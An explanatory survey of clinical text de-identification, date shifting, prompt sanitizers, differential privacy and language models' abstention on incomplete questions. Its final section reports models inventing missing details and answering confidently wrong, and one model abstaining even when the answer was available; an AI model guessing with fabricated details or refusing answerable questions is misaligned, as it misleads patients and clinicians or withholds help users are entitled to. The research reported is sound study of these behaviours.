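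Judged against human labels on 20 letters, CIRE caught only 54–71% of the passages that redaction had damaged, depending on the redaction tool. The team had tuned the prompt on those same letters, so CIRE may do worse elsewhere. On MIMIC summaries redacted by Llama, 64 of its 72 alarms were false.

Some of the misses occur because the prompt tells the model not to count the removal of test dates as a change in clinical information. One of its examples is a patient who tested positive in May 2001 and had a fever in April 2013. Redaction replaces both dates with [DATE], and the prompt gives "No" as the correct answer to whether clinical information has changed. But a doctor reading the redacted note could not tell whether the test came 12 years before the fever or the day after it.

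*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) applied CIRE to more tools and found no meaningful difference between types of model, except that Presidio scored about 0.10 lower. Since CIRE misses so many losses and doesn't measure their severity, similar scores are weak evidence that the tools do similar harm.

### Why earlier studies found little damage

Most earlier studies tested whether de-identified notes were still useful for training or running other software, and their results were reassuring. In 2013, *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* reported a test on 3,503 notes from a large American children's hospital. The best tool had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 95.1%, about as good as human annotators. De-identification barely affected how well other software could extract medication names.

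The Swedish researchers tested four ways of concealing identifiers: an invented substitute, a label, a row of Xs, and deletion of the whole sentence. They then trained software to find drugs, disorders, symptoms and body parts in the notes. Substitutes reduced the software's performance only a little, and labels and Xs reduced it somewhat more. Deleting sentences did much more harm, because identifiers and medical facts often appear in the same sentence. About two-thirds of the sentences that gave a patient's age also mentioned a disorder, as in "82 year old man with Alzheimers".

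Vakili and Dalianis trained language models on original and pseudonymized Swedish notes for three tasks, including assigning diagnosis codes. They found that pseudonymization did not significantly reduce performance on any of the tasks.

*Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller, 2022) compared seven techniques on six sets of English medical text. Replacing identifiers with Xs improved performance slightly, by an average of 0.4%. Replacing every number with Xs reduced performance by 5.1% on a task about medications, where numbers give the dose and strength. Merging the records of four patients into one document reduced it by an average of 21%.

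De-identification, the easiest technique, gave the least protection in an attack simulated by Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues. They assumed that the intruder had the original records and compared the words in each document. The intruder matched every de-identified note to its original, but only 28% of the documents that combined text from four patients. The researchers acknowledge that few intruders would have the original database.

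These results do not contradict the physicians' review, because they measure something different. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues trained their models on redacted notes but tested them on original ones. A model trained on thousands of notes can learn that carbimazole is a drug even if a tool has deleted the word from some of them. The test shows that redacted notes are good enough to learn from, but not whether someone can make the right decision about a patient from the redacted note alone.

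An average over a whole collection also hides rare losses. The three Swedish collections contained about 19,400 annotated clinical terms, but only 57 mentions of diseases and signs named after people. A tool that deleted all 57 would remove the diagnosis from the notes of every patient with Sjögren syndrome, but the overall score would hardly change because only about 0.3% of the terms would be affected.

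Suppose software sorts 1,000 referral letters into urgent and routine, and gets 900 right. Redaction then removes the deciding word from 10 of those 900, and the software missorts them. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, a difference that might also appear between two training runs of the same model. But if all 10 letters were urgent, 10 patients now wait longer than they should.

In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of task matters too. They used 102 notes from Dutch intensive-care patients and trained models on two tasks. The easier task was to classify a term as a drug or a disorder. The harder one was to decide whether a drug had caused a disorder or treated it, which depends on both terms and the text connecting them. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall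 and has a maximum of 1.

| Training notes | Drug or disorder? | Caused or treated? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Redacted by an off-the-shelf tagger | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Redacted by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The tagger cut the score on the harder task by more than half, while the language model had little effect. The researchers had not trained either tool on their own notes because they had so few.

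GPT-4o correctly removed 569 identifiers but wrongly removed 4,848 other items, or about 48 per note. Models trained on its output still scored near the top on both tasks. The test notes were originals, as in the study by Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues.

Miranda and colleagues also had to deliberately remove some medical content. Their list of identifiers includes rare diseases and their treatments, because a rare disease can single out a patient in a hospital or a town. A better tool would not solve this problem, since the diagnosis itself identifies the patient. The hospital would have to either keep this information and limit who can read the notes, or accept losing it.

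### Language models that read de-identified text

A language model that advises on a single patient, unlike one that learns from thousands, has to rely on whatever de-identification leaves in that patient's note.

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested five older models on 500 medical exam questions, with and without anonymization. Anonymization lowered scores by three to seven percentage points. Part of the loss came from over-redaction. In a question about an infertile man, the tool replaced "his wife" with an invented full name and three of the four answer options, all types of protein, with product labels. The model had answered the original question incorrectly but happened to get the altered one right, so this error raised its score.

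Exam questions are short, and their writers include most details for a reason. Hospital notes are longer and often repeat information, so a fact deleted in one place may remain in another. The loss on real notes may therefore differ in size from the loss on exam questions.

In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) worked with about 300,000 real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. The dataset's developers had replaced identifiers with underscores, which also removed some clinical terms and parts of section headings. The heading "Discharge ___", for example, could introduce either the patient's condition on leaving or the place the patient went next. The team used software to identify most of these headings from the usual order of the sections, and people resolved the remaining 5,461 cases by hand.

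The team then tested language models as diagnosticians on 10,000 cases from the data. A model could read parts of the patient's history, request examinations and order tests, and had to name one of 19 conditions. The larger models were right in 82–88% of cases, so the redacted notes evidently still contain a lot of useful information. But the team had selected cases with enough recorded evidence for a diagnosis and had no unredacted notes for comparison, so the test couldn't measure how many diagnoses the models missed because of the redaction. To find out, someone with access to the originals would have to give the same model both versions of the same patients' notes.

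Schwethelm and colleagues identify missing dates as another limitation. The developers of MIMIC removed explicit dates and times from the notes, which makes it hard to reconstruct the course of an illness. Only relative phrases such as "three years ago" and "since yesterday" remain.

### Shifting dates instead of deleting them

Doctors and researchers often need to know the order of events and the time between them, and the time of year can matter because some diseases are seasonal. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a review from 2010, noted that de-identification generally destroys this information. It described a remedy already used by a few systems, which moved all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days.

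If two events happened on days t₁ and t₂, and the shift is δ, then the interval between them stays the same:

(t₂ + δ) − (t₁ + δ) = t₂ − t₁

The patient described earlier came back from Ghana on 3 March and developed a fever on 9 March. Shifting her dates by 40 days changes these to 12 April and 18 April. Both new dates are false, but they are still six days apart, so a doctor can still consider malaria.

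The structured tables of MIMIC-III use this method. According to *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, a separate shift for each patient moves their hospital stays to between 2100 and 2200 but preserves the time of day, day of the week and approximate season. Patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old, because HIPAA treats exact ages above 89 as identifying. An analyst who doesn't know this could calculate a badly wrong average age, although ages over 300 are easy to notice.

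When each patient's dates are shifted separately, two people who shared a ward on the same night may appear to have been there decades apart. Researchers therefore cannot study how patients wait for care on a busy day, as *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* points out. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* adds that bed occupancy and nurses' workload may become impossible to calculate. It recommends that whoever prepares the data document for later users which measures the date shift has ruled out.

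Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, measured the effects of three ways of shifting dates, using data from almost four million stays in the public hospitals of greater Paris. The first method shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount. The second did the same, then shifted the date of birth by an additional amount. The third shifted the dates of birth, death and each hospital stay separately, which can put events in the wrong order.

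How much the date shifts distorted the results depended on what was being studied. For seasonal epidemics of flu and bronchiolitis, shifts of up to seven days made almost no difference, but larger shifts flattened the weekly peaks under all three methods. Survival estimates for patients with pancreatic cancer depend on the intervals between dates, and the first two methods preserved them well even with shifts of up to 100 days. The third method, which moved stays and deaths separately, distorted the survival curves, and the researchers advise against using it for any survival study.

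The average age in the full dataset hardly changed under any method, although individual patients' ages did. Shifting birth dates by up to 1,000 days strongly affected the results for patients with bronchiolitis, who are mostly small children.

Date shifting can also leave most patients identifiable. Cohen and colleagues imagined an attacker who knew a patient's sex, date of birth, dates of admission and discharge, hospitals and any date of death. Without any protection, this attacker could pick out 94% of patients. Moving all of a patient's dates together reduced this only slightly, because the intervals that researchers need also make a patient recognizable. The other two methods cut the share to between a half and a quarter, but did more damage to the data.

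Weekdays can reveal how many days a patient's dates were shifted. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a Dutch collection in which staff wrote 91.4% of the notes between Monday and Friday. If most of a patient's notes fall on weekends after shifting, an attacker can rule out many possible shifts.

In the Paris study, limiting the number of patients in a file protected privacy more than changing their dates. An attacker looking for a randomly chosen patient succeeded in a median of 86% of attempts with the full dataset, but in only 0.8% with a file limited to one disease, mainly because the patient was usually not in it. When the attacker knew that the patient was in the file, the median success rate was 100%. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving researchers a random sample of the patients with the disease,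 so that an attacker cannot be sure a particular patient is included. Researchers would have fewer patients to study, but the dates could stay accurate.

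## Prompts stripped of personal details before a language model sees them

Someone who asks a chatbot for help usually sends the question to a company's servers, along with any names, places and health details in it. Prompt sanitizers are programs that remove or change those details first, on the user's own computer or inside an employer's network. Sanitizing a prompt is in one respect easier than de-identifying a hospital note, because the prompt states the task, while the hospital rarely knows what the note's later readers will need.

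Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how few details a task needs. They point out that many people share personal information in the often mistaken belief that it improves the answer.

### The least revealing prompt that still works

They write the problem as a formula:

maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here x is the user's prompt, and a is a list with one action for each personal detail in it. Applying the actions gives an altered prompt, τ(x; a), which goes to the language model F. R then replaces any stand-ins in the model's answer with the original details. Priv measures how private the altered prompt is, Util measures how good the restored answer is, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality, regardless of any gain in privacy.

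There are three possible actions: retain, abstract and redact. A prompt with six details therefore has 3⁶ = 729 possible versions.

The researchers ranked versions of the prompt by privacy and tested the quality of the answers they produced. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o compared each new answer with the model's answer to the full prompt, and the new answer passed if it covered every key point in the user's message. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to pick the right option all five times.

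A small model was trained to judge which of two versions of a prompt reveals less personal information. It agreed with human raters on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed. The raters reached that level of agreement on fewer than half of the pairs, so judging which version is most private is partly subjective.

### One travel request, step by step

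In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Zhou and colleagues apply the search to a request for a travel plan. Four people are flying from Houston to San Francisco on January 25th and returning on January 28th. They want to spend two days in San Francisco and one in Yosemite National Park, California. The software finds six personal details: the four places and the two dates.

1. **Test each detail alone.** The software redacts one detail and keeps the other five. Without "San Francisco", the model replies that it needs more information, so the redaction fails. The software also tries a vaguer version of each detail. If a detail fails both ways, the software freezes it, and it stays in the prompt from then on.
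2. **Search the combinations.** The software starts with the most private version that the first stage allows. In this example, it abstracts San Francisco and Yosemite and redacts everything else. That version fails, so the software relaxes one detail at a time and always tests the most private remaining version next. It stops at the first one that passes.

The version that passes has the number 67 in the slides. It names Yosemite, replaces San Francisco and Houston with vaguer terms, and omits California and both dates.

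A vague description of Yosemite was good enough when the prompt still named San Francisco and California, but a combination of vague descriptions failed. One detail can make up for the loss of another, so a sanitizer that tests each detail separately may mark every one as removable and then ruin the prompt by removing them all.

The winning prompt also hides the month. A planner who doesn't know the trip is in January cannot allow for snow on Yosemite's roads. The answer passed anyway, probably because the user asked for an itinerary and didn't ask about the weather.

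### How much the models could do without

The researchers ran the search on 315 open-ended prompts from real chatbot users and 218 multiple-choice questions from medical and legal tests. They used nine models, all now old.

| Model | Open-ended: details redacted | Open-ended: details retained | Multiple choice: details redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
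| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) | 75.3% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep (32 billion parameters) | 60.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 kept its answer quality with 85.7% of the details redacted, and the smallest model did so with only 19.3% redacted. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models need less personal information. These two results fit that conclusion, but Exaone Deep needed more details than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size. A very small model may also be confused by a label such as [GEOLOCATION1], even when the place doesn't matter, so the smallest model's low figure could reflect that confusion as well as a need for the facts.

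Places and times were the hardest details to remove. In one of the two sets of user prompts, GPT-5 could do without 94% of names but only 69% of places and 78% of times. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule takes the most information out of these same two kinds of detail.

The removed details were also hard to guess. Two other language models tried to recover the original details from the minimized prompts and correctly guessed 3–8% of the redacted ones and 6–15% of the abstracted ones, depending on the dataset.

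### Why the figures are so high

The way the multiple-choice questions were selected favored redaction. The researchers kept a question only if all nine models answered the full version correctly five times out of five. This let them attribute any later failure to the missing details, but it also left only questions that a model with half a billion parameters could answer. It would have excluded most harder questions, where one symptom decides between two diseases.

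The medical results show that these questions did little to test the use of evidence. The 108 questions contained 743 pieces of health information, and GPT-5 still chose the right answers with 95.4% of those pieces redacted, which left too little for a doctor to diagnose a patient. The answer options and the remaining text may have given some answers away. GPT-5 may also have seen the questions during training, which the researchers say future work should take into account. A model could answer a memorized question without the symptoms, but it would need them to diagnose a new patient.

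Anonymization did lower medical exam scores in the experiment by Deußer and colleagues, which included questions that the models got wrong.

Many of the details in the other sets were incidental. The legal questions contain many names of parties, companies and courts, which rarely affect the legal principle. The researchers chose user prompts with at least three kinds of personal information, which tends to select long messages with details the model doesn't need. Someone who asks for a polite e-mail to a landlord needs the landlord's name in the final text, but the model doesn't need it to write the e-mail.

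The search can also pass a bad prompt by luck. GPT-4o judges each open-ended answer once, and the search may test dozens of versions. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of inadequate answers. If the search tries 20 inadequate versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real errors would tend to repeat from one version to the next, so the true risk is probably lower. The search can also reveal more than necessary, since some prompts that hid more than its result still passed the quality check.

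Finally, the search cannot protect anyone who is using a chatbot now. To judge an open-ended answer, it needs the model's answer to the full prompt, so the full prompt has to go to the model first. For a multiple-choice question, it needs the correct answer. The search is useful as a benchmark for methods that have to strip a prompt before it is sent.

### Asking a model what it needs

The obvious method is to ask a language model which personal details it can do without. Zhou and colleagues gave eight of the models each prompt with a list of its personal details, and asked them to choose the most private actions that would keep the answer just as good. The models mostly chose to reveal more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5.

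A comparison with GPT-5 could be unfair to a weaker model that really does need more. But the gap remains when each model's choices are set beside the search results for that same model:

| Model | Legal: chose to redact | Legal: search redacted | Medical: chose to redact | Medical: search redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 98.8% | 54.6% | 96.4% |
| Exaone Deep | 69.9% | 73.1% | 54.9% | 75.8% |
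| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.0% | 100% | 0.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 97.2% |

GPT-4.1 replaced nearly everything with a vaguer version instead of redacting it, although its instructions ranked redaction as more private. The researchers suggest that models may be unable to identify the information they need.

The legal questions are better evidence of oversharing than the medical ones. GPT-4.1 redacted none of 94 names, though it could answer correctly without 93 of them. On the medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 85% of the health information and made most of the ages vaguer. By the search's standard this is gross oversharing, so a sanitizer trained to imitate the search on these questions would learn to delete symptoms. For a real patient with an undiagnosed disease, though, sharing this much would be sensible.

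### Placeholders and pseudonyms

Sanitizers available today use simpler rules. The table applies the main ones to an invented prompt: "Dana Reed, 50, earns $8,000 a month at Google. Her account number is 4417-2093. When can she retire?"

| Method | What the model might read | Restoring the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "[NAME], [AGE], earns [SALARY] a month at [COMPANY]" | Software swaps the originals back in | No figures to calculate with |
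| Pseudonym | "Carla Moss, 50, earns $8,000 a month at Microsoft" | Software swaps the originals back in | Facts about the wrong company |
| Abstraction | "A middle-aged employee of a large technology company" | Only in part | Generic advice |
| Format-preserving encryption | "Her account number is 8052-6617" | A secret key decrypts the number | No use for ages or salaries |
| Noise | "51, earns $7,700 a month" | Impossible without a record of the originals | Error near a cutoff |

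Placeholders work well when the model only has to copy a detail from the prompt into the answer. In 2025, researchers compared them with pseudonyms on invented requests for cover letters, business e-mails and personal introductions. Software put the original details back into the answers, and a language model then graded them out of 10. GPT-4o's answers scored 9.95 with the full prompt, 9.37 with placeholders and at best 8.69 with pseudonyms. A pseudonym can mislead the model. If "Google" becomes "Microsoft", for example, a cover letter may praise Windows, and restoring the name then credits Google with Windows.

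Pseudonyms hid the originals better, however. GPT-4o guessed 17% of the details behind placeholders, but only about 2% of those behind the best pseudonyms. Adding a short description to each placeholder, such as "a private research university", raised the best score to 9.70 but let GPT-4o guess 54% of the originals. The invented requests mostly named famous organizations, which are easier to guess than a local dentist.

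Placeholders fail when the question is about the detail they replace. Grötzner and Tippe cite a history question about whether Russians and Siberians fled north when the Mongols invaded. Microsoft's Presidio replaced the names of both peoples and the destination with labels. This made the question unanswerable without protecting anyone's privacy, because the question named no private person.

### Abstraction by a gateway

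Grötzner and Tippe built a gateway that uses a language model to decide what to change in a prompt, following a written code based on the GDPR and German trade-secret law. It first deletes sensitive details that the task doesn't need. It then replaces direct identifiers with consistent fictional ones and makes other details vaguer. It redacts only as a last resort. It aims to leave a description that fits at least five people or organizations, though the language model can only estimate that number.

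The researchers compared the gateway with Presidio on 127 prompts. The biggest difference was in trade secrets that a reader could work out only from context. The gateway neutralized about 90% of them and Presidio 3%, because Presidio looks for familiar patterns and internal project names don't follow any.

Human reviewers then compared the answers to the original and sanitized prompts. They counted a loss as severe if the answer to the sanitized prompt was generic, included information made up for lack of context, or was a refusal to help.

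| Prompts | Severe loss with the gateway | Severe loss with Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| 75 ordinary prompts | 12 | 13 |
| 25 invented prompts dense with personal data | 7 | 4 |
| 27 difficult prompts, many of them long personal stories | 4 | 11 |

The gateway did much better on long stories, but it still spoiled about one in six ordinary prompts. The groups are small, so the difference of three prompts in the second row could easily be due to chance.

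One failure shows how abstraction can mislead a model. A user couldn't activate a program called PhotoMaster Pro X and quoted the error code ACT_005. The gateway changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" but left the code, which belongs only to PhotoMaster, so the model answered with irrelevant troubleshooting steps. A label such as [PRODUCT] would at least have shown the model that the name was missing.

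Grötzner and Tippe use this case, among others, to argue that privacy and usefulness can be incompatible in technical work, but it looks more like a misjudgment. The program's name is the same for every customer. The license key in the same prompt could identify the buyer, but the gateway had already redacted it. A company's own secret error code would be a harder case, because the same detail would be both identifying and useful.

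The researchers could trace the mistake to the sanitizer because the gateway records a reason for every replacement.

The gateway isn't yet a finished product. It has to run somewhere the user trusts, but the three small models that the researchers tried on an ordinary graphics card couldn't clean prompts reliably. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a cloud model, to simulate a capable local one. A real user couldn't do this without disclosing the original prompts. Gemini took 14 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio.

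### Encrypting values whose format matters

In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues divide sensitive details by how the model uses them. A name, an account number or a Social Security number can be replaced with any other of the same kind, but the replacement for an age or a salary has to be close to the real figure.

Their system, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, applies format-preserving encryption to the first group. This turns each value into another of the same form, so the Social Security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. The model can copy and compare the encrypted numbers as usual, and the user's secret key restores the originals in its answer. The system doesn't need to keep a list of replacements.

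GPT-4 answered questions more accurately when the substitutes for personal details kept the original format. The researchers gave it 31 questions about facts in short documents. It answered all of them correctly with format-preserving encryption. Its score fell to 71% when ordinary encryption turned the details into random strings, and to 77% with random substitutes in the wrong format, such as eight digits for a five-digit ZIP code.

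The software encrypts only the values it finds, so a user who describes a mental illness in ordinary sentences gets no protection. The researchers leave that problem to future work.

### Noise on numbers and the warfarin study

Encrypting a salary would make financial advice useless, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add random noise to such numbers instead. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a method first developed for statistics about groups. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results O:

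Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result. The probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. A smaller budget means more privacy and more noise.

An early medical test showed how much harm the noise can do. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding.

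Researchers had published formulas that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from genes, age, height and other facts. Fredrikson and colleagues found that an attacker could run such a formula backwards. Given a patient's stable dose and background, the attacker could infer the patient's variant of one gene with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% when guessing from how common each variant is.

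They then built differentially private versions of the formula from the records of 2,644 patients, using two methods. One adds noise to the calculation that fits the formula. The other creates artificial patient records from noisy counts and fits the formula to those.

To see how the noise would affect patients, they simulated a 90-day clinical trial with data from another 853 people. Each simulated patient started on a standard 10 mg dose, a dose from the ordinary genetic formula, or a dose from a private one. Simulated doctors then measured how fast the blood clotted and adjusted the dose.

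A budget of 1 or less protected patients' genetic information. But at budgets up to 5, the private formulas raised the risks of stroke, bleeding and death by as much as 26% compared with the standard dose, although the rise in bleeding at a budget of 5 was not statistically significant with the artificial records. The private formulas improved on the standard dose only at budgets of 20 or more, which gave the genetic information little protection. At the budgets that protected privacy, patients would have been safer on the standard dose, which ignores their genes and so reveals nothing about them.

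This study added noise to the dosing model, not to a prompt. The model applied distorted weights to each patient's true details, so one unlucky draw of noise could affect everyone whose dose was set with that model. Noise in a prompt distorts one user's figures and doesn't change the model.

Methods for prompts have since become more selective. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add noise only where the size of a number matters, and they use a variant called metric differential privacy, which gives the most protection between similar values. For two possible values v and v′:

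Pr[M(v) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·|v − v′|) · Pr[M(v′) ∈ O]

With ε = 0.1 per year of age, any given output is at most 1.65 times as likely for a person of 40 as for one of 45. Between ages 40 and 80, the factor can reach 55. The output therefore reveals little about the exact age, but it often lets an observer, or the model that gives the advice, distinguish a young adult from a pensioner.

The system can also keep related numbers consistent. If a prompt gives both an age and a year of birth, the system can add noise to the age and calculate a matching year. Otherwise, the prompt might give someone's age as 25 and year of birth as 1960. When a prompt contains several separate numbers, they share one privacy budget, so each gets more noise.

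The researchers tested the noise on questions about company accounts. These are GPT-4o's errors relative to the correct answer:

| Privacy budget ε | Median error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| No noise | 0% |

At a budget of 1, a quarter of the answers were off by about 99% or more, which the median doesn't show. GPT-4o also made very large errors on the worst quarter of the questions when it had the true figures, so the noise wasn't the main cause.

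These budgets limit what a prompt reveals about a number, so they aren't comparable with those in the warfarin study, which limit what a formula reveals about a patient in the training data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't test drug doses. An error of 4% does little harm to a savings plan, but it can move an income across the limit for a benefit, or a test result across the threshold for treatment.

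The noise also leaves no visible mark in the sanitized prompt. The system deliberately stores neither prompts nor replacements after a session, which protects users if someone breaks in. But a reviewer who later sees only the sanitized prompt cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the noise, unless the user has kept the original.

### Predicting whether a sanitized prompt is still usable

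Some systems add noise to words as well as numbers. They represent each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, move the point at random, and replace the word with one near the new position.

Text sanitization can leave personal details exposed or make a prompt unreadable. In *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024) sanitized an invented paragraph about a woman called Emily Carter. At a mild setting, her name became "Rachel guiName", but her Social Security number, 123-45-6789, became "127.456789", which still contains the last six digits. At a stronger setting, the text became a string of unrelated fragments, some of them not in English.

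The same amount of noise also affects some texts much more than others. The researchers had Llama 3, a language model, summarize sanitized news articles, then scored how close each summary was in meaning to the original article, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning very similar. At one noise setting, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62. A user therefore can't tell from the noise setting alone how close a summary will be to the original.

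Sending several versions until one works would waste money and weaken the protection, because the provider could average the versions to cancel out the noise. Carpentier and colleagues propose testing the prompt locally first:

1. Software on the user's side adds noise to the text.
2. A small local model summarizes both the original and the noisy text.
3. The software compares the two texts and their summaries, and predicts how well the large model would do with the noisy one.
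4. If the prediction is good enough, the noisy text goes to the large model. Otherwise the software tries less noise, as far as the organization's privacy policy allows.

The researchers counted a prediction as failed if it missed the true score by more than 0.1. In the best case, the local test cut failed predictions from 36% to 16%. The share of prompts that would have wasted money because the prediction was too optimistic fell from 19% to 7%. Part of this gain came from having the local model repair the noisy text before either model summarized it. Without the repair, failed predictions fell only to 28%.

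Unlike the search by Zhou and colleagues, this test never requires the large model to see the full prompt. It can compare a summary with the original article, which stays on the user's computer, but a request for medical or legal advice has no such original to check the answer against. The similarity score measures overall meaning, so it is better at catching useless answers than fluent ones with one wrong name or a reversed test result, which could still score well.

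If no version is both private enough and usable, the prompt isn't sent, and the small model on the user's side answers from the full text. Its summaries of unaltered articles scored 0.80 on average, compared with 0.86 for Llama 3, so in this task the user would lose little summary quality by sending nothing.

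## How language models answer when needed facts are missing

A language model that lacks a fact it needs can ask for it, decline to answer or guess. Several research groups have measured how often models decline and how often they guess.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Write ŷ for the model's answer, y for the correct answer and c for the model's confidence. Then, for every p between 0 and 1:

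P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p

Expected calibration error measures how much a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. Researchers sort the model's answers into bands by confidence and, for each band, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

Abstention means declining to answer because information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts replies that express uncertainty or point out what the question lacks as abstention. In one of its examples, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

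A model can be well calibrated without detecting that a fact is missing. In the earlier malaria example, the 1% estimate was correct on average even without the travel field. To abstain, a model would have to identify travel history as a missing fact that could change the answer.

### Why training can discourage "I cannot tell"

Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always beats declining, even at one chance in four. If each wrong answer costs λ points, the average becomes p − λ(1 − p), and guessing pays only when:

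p > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and more than 90% sure when the penalty is nine points.

Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this problem in models from 2024 and 2025. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For three of the datasets, they deleted everything before the final question in math and science problems.

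They compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary model each was adapted from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less when they should have. They did worse even in math and science, the subjects their training had emphasized. More time to reason made one of them more accurate but no better at abstaining, and worse at it on one dataset. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing details.

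The researchers also tested successive versions of one model during its training. The model abstained much less often on questions with missing context after it learned to imitate example answers. After a later stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, it abstained less often across the datasets overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few incomplete questions and that the reward favored definite answers. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

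Training can also encourage abstention. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on a single problem about a payphone, leaving out the sentence that gave the initial rate. The model became more likely to abstain on other unanswerable questions. Repeating the training with the sentence restored removed the improvement, so it must have come from the missing fact and not from the problem's wording.

### Medical questions without a correct option

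*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It replaced each question's correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked the models to choose an option and state their confidence.

Their main safety measure, the Unsafe Confident Error Rate (UCER), is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with high confidence, here at least 80%:

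UCER = confident wrong answers ÷ all questions

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | UCER | Share of wrong answers that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 23% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% | 98% |

The last column divides the UCER by the share of questions on which the model did not abstain, which is 84.4% for LLaMA. The paper also gives 79.8% for LLaMA's wrong answers, which cannot be right if 82.8% of its answers were both wrong and confident.

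GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors. Its average confidence was 69%, compared with 81% on the original questions. A doctor would get some warning from seeing the confidence figure, but none from seeing only the chosen option.

In a separate experiment, the researchers left the questions and options intact but warned the models that clinical details might be missing. GPT-5 was the best calibrated at every level of warning. With the strongest warning, it was right 83.6% of the time and its average confidence was 79.8%. Its calibration error was 0.048, compared with 0.079 for GPT-4o and 0.473 for Mistral.

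The questions were complete, so the warnings were false alarms. Tahermazandarani and colleagues criticize the models for staying confident despite the warnings, but there was little reason for a model to lower its confidence if it could detect that the question was complete.

The main experiment has a more serious limit because it removed an answer option, not a fact about a patient. For example, a question might ask which vitamin prevents scurvy and offer only A, D, K and "insufficient information". Someone who knows the answer is vitamin C has enough information but no true option to choose. The low abstention rates may partly reflect this wording, and they are weak evidence of whether a model would notice that a patient's travel history was missing.

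The study also didn't measure how often the models would choose "insufficient information" when the correct answer was still on the list. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions from Arctic research papers, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They tested eight newer models on these questions with and without the correct answer among the choices.

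ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time even when the correct answer was available. Removing the answer raised its abstention rate by only 11.1 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose by 10.8 points, and the average rise across all eight models was 5.05 points. Only the increases for Astra and Fable were statistically significant. A model that abstains often may therefore be cautious in general rather than especially good at noticing that the answer is missing.

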